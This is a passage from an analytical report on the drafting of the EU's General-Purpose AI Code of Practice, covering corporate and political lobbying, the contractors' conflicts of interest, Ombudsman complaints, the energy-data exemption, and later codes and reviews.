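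Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some people in the EU had made Big Tech signatures "the currency of the Code's success", and that this let companies dilute the Code by threatening not to sign. A civil society representative similarly told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, and that the organisers therefore wanted to give them "enough to get them to sign".

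Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the Commission had more leverage than it realised, because the AI Act would bind the companies whether they signed or not, and the Commission could make the Code generally valid without their consent. Their reading of the law was right, but to use that power the Commission would have had to impose an unpopular text in the last weeks before the duties began to apply, while it was promising businesses simpler rules.

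Peukert thinks the text of 10 July already reflected the red lines of all the key actors, since it could not otherwise have been signed and approved within three weeks. This supports the idea that the chairs and the Commission took the companies' limits into account in advance. If so, closing the provider workshops would have removed only part of the companies' influence.

### Pressure from politicians

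The strongest protest over the discrimination change came in late March 2025, when a group of the AI Act's negotiators, led by Brando Benifei, wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* counts seven MEPs, all of whom had been lead negotiators for Parliament or for their political groups. Corporate Europe Observatory counts eight current and former MEPs.

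They objected that the third draft had made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy "suddenly entirely voluntary", which was "never the intention" of the final negotiations. According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they asked Virkkunen to reject the Code "if necessary".

The MEPs also had access. Benifei told Fortune that he and other former negotiators had met the AI Office's experts on the day they sent the letter, and that he saw "space for improvement". Marietje Schaake, who chaired the fourth working group, welcomed their suggestions for the wording. The final Code moved partway towards the MEPs' position. It is as hard to prove that the letter caused this change as that Google's paper caused the earlier one.

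US business and political leaders, by contrast, pushed for lighter rules. In December 2024, Heiber and Torres (2024) of the US Chamber of Commerce criticised the first draft for going beyond the AI Act and burdening American companies disproportionately. At the Paris AI summit in February, Vice President JD Vance warned Europe against "tightening the screws" on US tech companies, and Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Meta and Google had criticised the Code a week before the summit, and the much weaker third draft appeared a month after it. Because the chairs coordinated every draft with the Commission, US pressure on the Commission is a plausible way for companies to have influenced the text outside the provider workshops.

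The US mission to the EU then complained formally in a letter to the Commission and several European governments, according to MLex's *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*. MLex's *How the US government wants to rewrite EU’s code of practice* reports that the US government wanted the EU to pause implementing the AI Act or at least fix what it saw as flaws in the Code. The Commission confirmed in late April that it had received the letter.

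This letter came too late to have influenced the third draft, and the EU did not grant the pause. Benifei had doubted that concessions would achieve anything with the Trump administration, saying "it would never be enough".

### The contractors

The consultants Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS were intermediaries between the participants and the chairs. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that these contractors managed stakeholder relations, prepared meetings by collecting questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting.

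Summarising submissions is the sensitive part of the contractors' work. A chair with more than 300 submissions to consider in a few weeks would have to rely partly on summaries, and whoever writes a summary decides which objections stand out. There is no evidence that the contractors slanted any summaries.

All three had ties to companies that the Code would cover:

- Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, while Wavestone was already working for the AI Office. Wavestone was also a partner of Amazon's cloud business and had worked with Google's.
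- Accenture bought Intellera in April 2024. It describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia.
- CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Members pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, and get access to its task forces and a say in its research priorities.

Under the EU's Financial Regulation, the Commission should reject a contractor if a conflicting interest could affect its ability to do the work in an "independent, impartial and objective manner". The Commission had asked bidders to declare conflicts. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied EU conflict-of-interest policy, told the campaigners that the Commission has wide discretion here and that business ties don't automatically amount to a conflict. He thought the arrangement was "not illegal" but possibly problematic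 from a democratic point of view. He thought the important questions were whether the contractors had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked them. Wavestone declined to discuss its tasks and did not answer questions about conflicts. The other two contractors did not respond.

In early June 2025, the campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They said the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reports their complaint that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules and that the Commission should have turned them down.

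Two earlier cases gave them some hope. In 2020, the Ombudsman found that the Commission should have been "more vigilant" before it hired the asset manager BlackRock for a study on bank supervision, as Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case* reports. In a case the European Ombudsman (2023) closed three years later, the Commission itself had ended a consultancy's contract for a study on merger policy because people might see the result as biased. Both contractors were hired to write policy studies, though, so the complaint about the Code is harder to win if its contractors only organised meetings. It is considerably stronger if they decided how the chairs saw the comments.

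No decision on the complaint is known. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that in spring 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, listed three ongoing inquiries into AI, none of them about the contractors. One concerned possible gaps between the Act and the Code, including on energy use. Anjinho closed that inquiry in October and called on the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

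## What was learned after the Code was published

The AI Office and the AI Board published positive adequacy assessments on 1 August 2025, three weeks after the Code came out and one day before the duties for GPAI models began to apply. Twenty-six companies signed at first, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of "over-reach" that would hold back advanced AI in Europe, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it complies on transparency and copyright. The Act provides for almost the reverse case, in which a provider of less capable models signs up only to the transparency and copyright duties. Peukert, the copyright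 co-chair, doubts that a court will ever decide whether providers may choose between chapters, because companies benefit from the choice and the Commission accepts it.

The list of signatories has barely grown since. In April 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page listed 28 signatories plus xAI. Meta still hadn't signed, and neither had Apple, which was reportedly on the invitation list for the provider workshops, or Alibaba, which had met Peukert. Five of the eight AI and technology companies in Peukert's meeting log hadn't signed. Some of them may not see themselves as GPAI providers, but companies could evidently put their views to the chairs without signing the Code.

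Signing is also a fairly light commitment at first. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), a signatory can withdraw at any time, and the AI Office will assume good faith if a new signatory hasn't yet put everything into practice. Companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did, may still end up using the Code as a benchmark, because the Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with it.

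### A co-chair's verdict

Peukert has written the most detailed known retrospective by any of the chairs. He counts the timing as a success because the Code, though late, was finished, signed and endorsed before the duties took effect. He takes this as proof that the Act gives everyone the right incentives. He also sees the AI Office's decision to use the same approach for its next code as a sign of success. That is weaker evidence, since an office short of time may reuse a method because it already has one.

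Peukert first criticizes the haste of the rulemaking. Legislators had added the GPAI duties in a hurry after ChatGPT appeared, and the Code's drafters then had to hurry too. He points out that digital technology made this pace possible as well as necessary. The chairs and participants met almost entirely online, often at short notice and across time zones. He warns that this speed can produce unclear or insufficient rules.

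Peukert's clearest examples come from the Act, which leaves open how a code gains approval and whether a company may sign only part of one. There is also some evidence about the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) covers a single commitment, the one on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It examines how companies should interpret the commitment and which parts they should put into practice first. It concentrates on the measure that requires companies to assign four kinds of responsibility (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), because "the need for clarification is greatest here".

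So a company that signed in August 2025 waited more than a year for this guidance. But the study can't show that haste caused the problem. The chairs may have kept the measure general on purpose, so that companies with very different structures could apply it. Lawyers also write long interpretations of carefully drafted laws.

Peukert's second criticism is that nobody is clearly accountable for the result. The chairs controlled the drafting, the companies decided whether to sign, and the AI Office and the AI Board decided whether to endorse. No one controlled all three steps, and there was no formal vote. The Commission and the Board acted last but, in Peukert's words, "rubber-stamped" a text that already respected the main actors' red lines.

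He thinks the support of experts, stakeholders, member states and the Commission gives the Code's legitimacy a fairly solid basis, and that the two official assessments count most. He seems to overstate the stakeholders' support, since many rightsholders had refused to support the third draft and nobody asked the participants whether they supported the final text. His criticism of the process is more convincing than his praise, partly because he helped draft the Code.

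### Experts instead of consensus

Peukert knows of no other EU instrument short of legislation that independent experts were asked to draft in a similar way. Companies that draw up codes of conduct under EU data protection law may hire consultants, but they still control the text and are responsible for it. The chairs' role is hard to foresee from the Act itself, which lists independent experts only among those who may "support the process".

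Technical standards are the most useful comparison, because harmonised standards are supposed to replace codes eventually. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, write these standards in working groups. Each group has a "convenor", who prepares drafts much as the Code's chairs did. The convenor must also bring the members to a consensus, whereas the chairs could overrule the participants and did so.

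This freedom saved much time. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, says that CEN and CENELEC may need up to three years for the AI standards they are already writing, which concern other parts of the Act. In June 2026, the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to amend the Act. The Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the amendments postpone parts of the law so that the necessary standards and support can be in place. The GPAI duties, by contrast, began on the original date with a Code that was ten weeks late, although the Commission had not requested a standard on GPAI models.

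The comparison makes the Code look slightly better than it should, because a harmonised standard has a stronger legal effect and so deserves more care. Consensus would also have made it easier to tell who supported the text. Official accounts cite more than a thousand participants in support of the Code, though many of them never agreed to it.

Standards bodies are not necessarily more open, however. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency in the development of EU AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Replacing the chairs with a standards committee would therefore not, by itself, have satisfied those who complained about closed meetings.

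### Outside verdicts

On 6 August 2025, Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, reported that some civil society groups believed US companies had privileged access, while others praised the process as inclusive but found its speed and technical demands a barrier. Chatham House itself called the process "transparent, inclusive" and thought the drafters had given future decision-makers a playbook for making democratic decisions about AI.

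The process is hard to call "transparent" when participants say they never received workshop minutes and a confidentiality declaration binds the chairs until 2030. Chatham House also saw unsolved problems, and wanted the AI Office to work with the drafters on a public report about how to keep an inclusive consultation from becoming overcrowded, which meetings to open or close, and how regulators should deal with lobbying by some of the world's most powerful companies. Regulators elsewhere could then learn from the answers.

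The AI Office does not appear to have published such a report. The chairs can't easily write one themselves, because they promised confidentiality. Peukert could say a good deal based on public documents and his general experience, but he could not say, for instance, how the chairs dealt with a particular objection from Google. For a review to be useful, the Office would have to release the chairs from at least part of that promise.

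In September 2025, Torchio and Goodger judged that the Commission had mostly managed an inclusive process skilfully, but that it became less transparent around the third draft. They rely on unnamed experts who took part in the working groups. They also thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, two nonprofits that campaign on AI safety. Pour Demain's Jimmy Farrell had already spoken to Corporate Europe Observatory for its investigation, so the two accounts may share a source.

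The late third draft and the lack of a fourth support them anyway. Torchio and Goodger think the loss of transparency partly explains why a May 2025 press report that the Commission was considering pausing the AI Act set off so much speculation.

The two analysts add that the chairs made significant concessions in the last few months of drafting. The timing could be a concern because participants could see least of the process then. But the same months also brought changes the analysts welcomed, including the removal of the separate tier of optional risks, where the third draft had put discrimination. The reduced openness evidently didn't help only the companies, though it made it harder for anyone to find out why a rule had changed.

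Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who lead the European Parliament's working group on the AI Act, welcomed the Code. According to CADE's summary of their statement, *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025), they acknowledged the lobbying and geopolitical pressure but thought the text still balanced the concerns of industry and civil society. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that they called the Code a "compromise" and a "first level of protection", and worried about how it would work in practice.

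Benifei's approval has some significance because in March he had been willing to see the Code rejected. But the final text had moved partway towards what he and his colleagues had asked for, so he was partly approving changes he had sought.

Some critics of the drafting process now want the Code enforced. Before the Code appeared, an employee of The Future Society accused US companies of weakening it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026, The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French AI safety centre CeSIA urged EU leaders to enforce it fully. The groups want the EU to be able to check what companies report about themselves, since the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. They can still think the drafting was unfair, because even an imperfect code can be enforced.

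### The energy exemption

A dispute about energy use shows the practical effects of unclear accountability. The AI Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume, including during development, but the Code makes an exception for missing energy data.

Sergey Lagodinsky, an MEP who had followed the Act through Parliament, objected to the exception before the Code had any official effect. On 29 July 2025, he called it a loophole that violated the Act and urged the Commission to fix it in the adequacy assessment, according to *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The positive assessments came three days later.

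The Commission told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. He complained to the Ombudsman, arguing that the exception made the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, October 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*). He also wanted the Commission to approve the Code by an implementing act, so that it would apply uniformly across the EU.

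The Commission's answer is hard to reconcile with its role in the drafting. Its officials had commented on the drafts, so they had several chances to raise the energy exception before the text was final. Afterwards, the Commission presented itself as able only to accept or reject the Code. The chairs had finished their work by then, so an MEP who believed that the Code contradicted the law had nobody to ask for a correction.

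The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026). She asked the Commission to address the energy rules, explain why it could not assess individual parts of the Code, and set out how it would decide whether to give the Code general validity. The European Ombudsman's announcement, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* (2026), describes the Code as "drawn up by stakeholders", which credits the text to the people who had commented on it.

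Anjinho's closing appeal on energy data, which the European Ombudsman published on 8 October 2026, does not bind the Commission. The Commission has paid for a study on how to measure the energy use and emissions of AI models. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the study may lead to a measurement framework under the Act. An agreed method would give companies less reason to say they lack the figures.

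### The second code

The AI Office soon had a chance to apply what it had learned to another code of practice. Article 50 of the Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content and, in some cases, to label it for the public, and it provides for a code to help them comply. Torchio and Goodger still described this code as upcoming in late September 2025, and it was open for signature by July 2026, so the process took ten months at most.

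The AI Office had announced it would follow essentially the same approach as before, and independent experts again wrote the text, but the results differ in several ways.

| | GPAI Code | Code on AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Three chapters, from four working groups | Two sections, one for providers and one for deployers |
| Who can sign | Providers of GPAI models | Providers and deployers of generative AI systems, makers of marking and detection tools, and model providers |
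| Early signatories | 26 | About 190 |
| Latest known count | 28, plus xAI for one chapter (April 2026) | 266 (November 2026) |
| Meta | Refused | Signed the section for providers |

Deployers are organisations that use an AI system, such as a newspaper that publishes generated images. The second code's structure follows the Act more closely, because the Act gives providers and deployers different duties. The Commission also made partial signing an ordinary part of the design by inviting organisations to sign only the sections that apply to them. This avoided the legal puzzle that xAI had caused by signing only part of the first Code. The arrangement is tidier, whether or not the AI Office based it on that experience.

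The number of signatures is much weaker evidence about the drafting, because far more organisations publish AI-generated content than develop large models. The European Commission (2026) lists Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors among the signatories, and about half of the first 190 were small and recent companies. Meta's signature is more informative, because it suggests that the company objected in 2025 to what the GPAI Code required and not to signing EU codes in general.

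Both codes received positive assessments in time for the duties they cover, so the AI Office has shown twice that outside experts can deliver a usable text to a short deadline. It does not seem to have adopted the official procedure, with rules on transparency and fair representation, that Torchio and Goodger asked for. EU law regulates how standards bodies work but not how the Commission runs the drafting of a code, so the next participants will again depend largely on what the AI Office decides to offer them.

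### Revising the Code

The AI Office has promised to review the GPAI Code at least every two years, which puts the first review in 2027 at the latest. If the technology or the risks change, it may propose formal updates earlier and may use a streamlined procedure. A statement on the safety chapter, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, recommends a similar schedule. It says reviews should include independent experts and other stakeholders but need not be as thorough as the original nine-month process, and that the Commission should be able to make emergency updates in very rare cases.

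A lighter procedure would spare small organisations some work but could also leave them out. The European Commission has said it will share any updated text with the signatories and invite them to sign again, but it has made no similar promise to the former Plenary.

Since January 2026, a task force led by the AI Office has brought together signatories including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to discuss guidance, technical developments and research on the Code (Bertuzzi, *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*, 2026). By 17 July it had met four times, most recently to discuss safety and copyright (CADE, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, 2026). Talking to the companies that have to apply the Code makes sense, but by the time anyone else joins the discussion, these meetings could already have shaped the AI Office's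 view of what needs changing.

Other groups have better places to be heard than they did in 2024. Uuk reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, which advises on the law as a whole, met for the second time in November 2026 and elected two co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial interests. The AI Board, which was barely running when the first drafts came out, had met ten times by November 2026. Member states should therefore find it easier to contribute to a revision.

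The companies will keep the bargaining power they had the first time. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and each new version needs their signature, so the Commission will again have to consider which changes they would accept.
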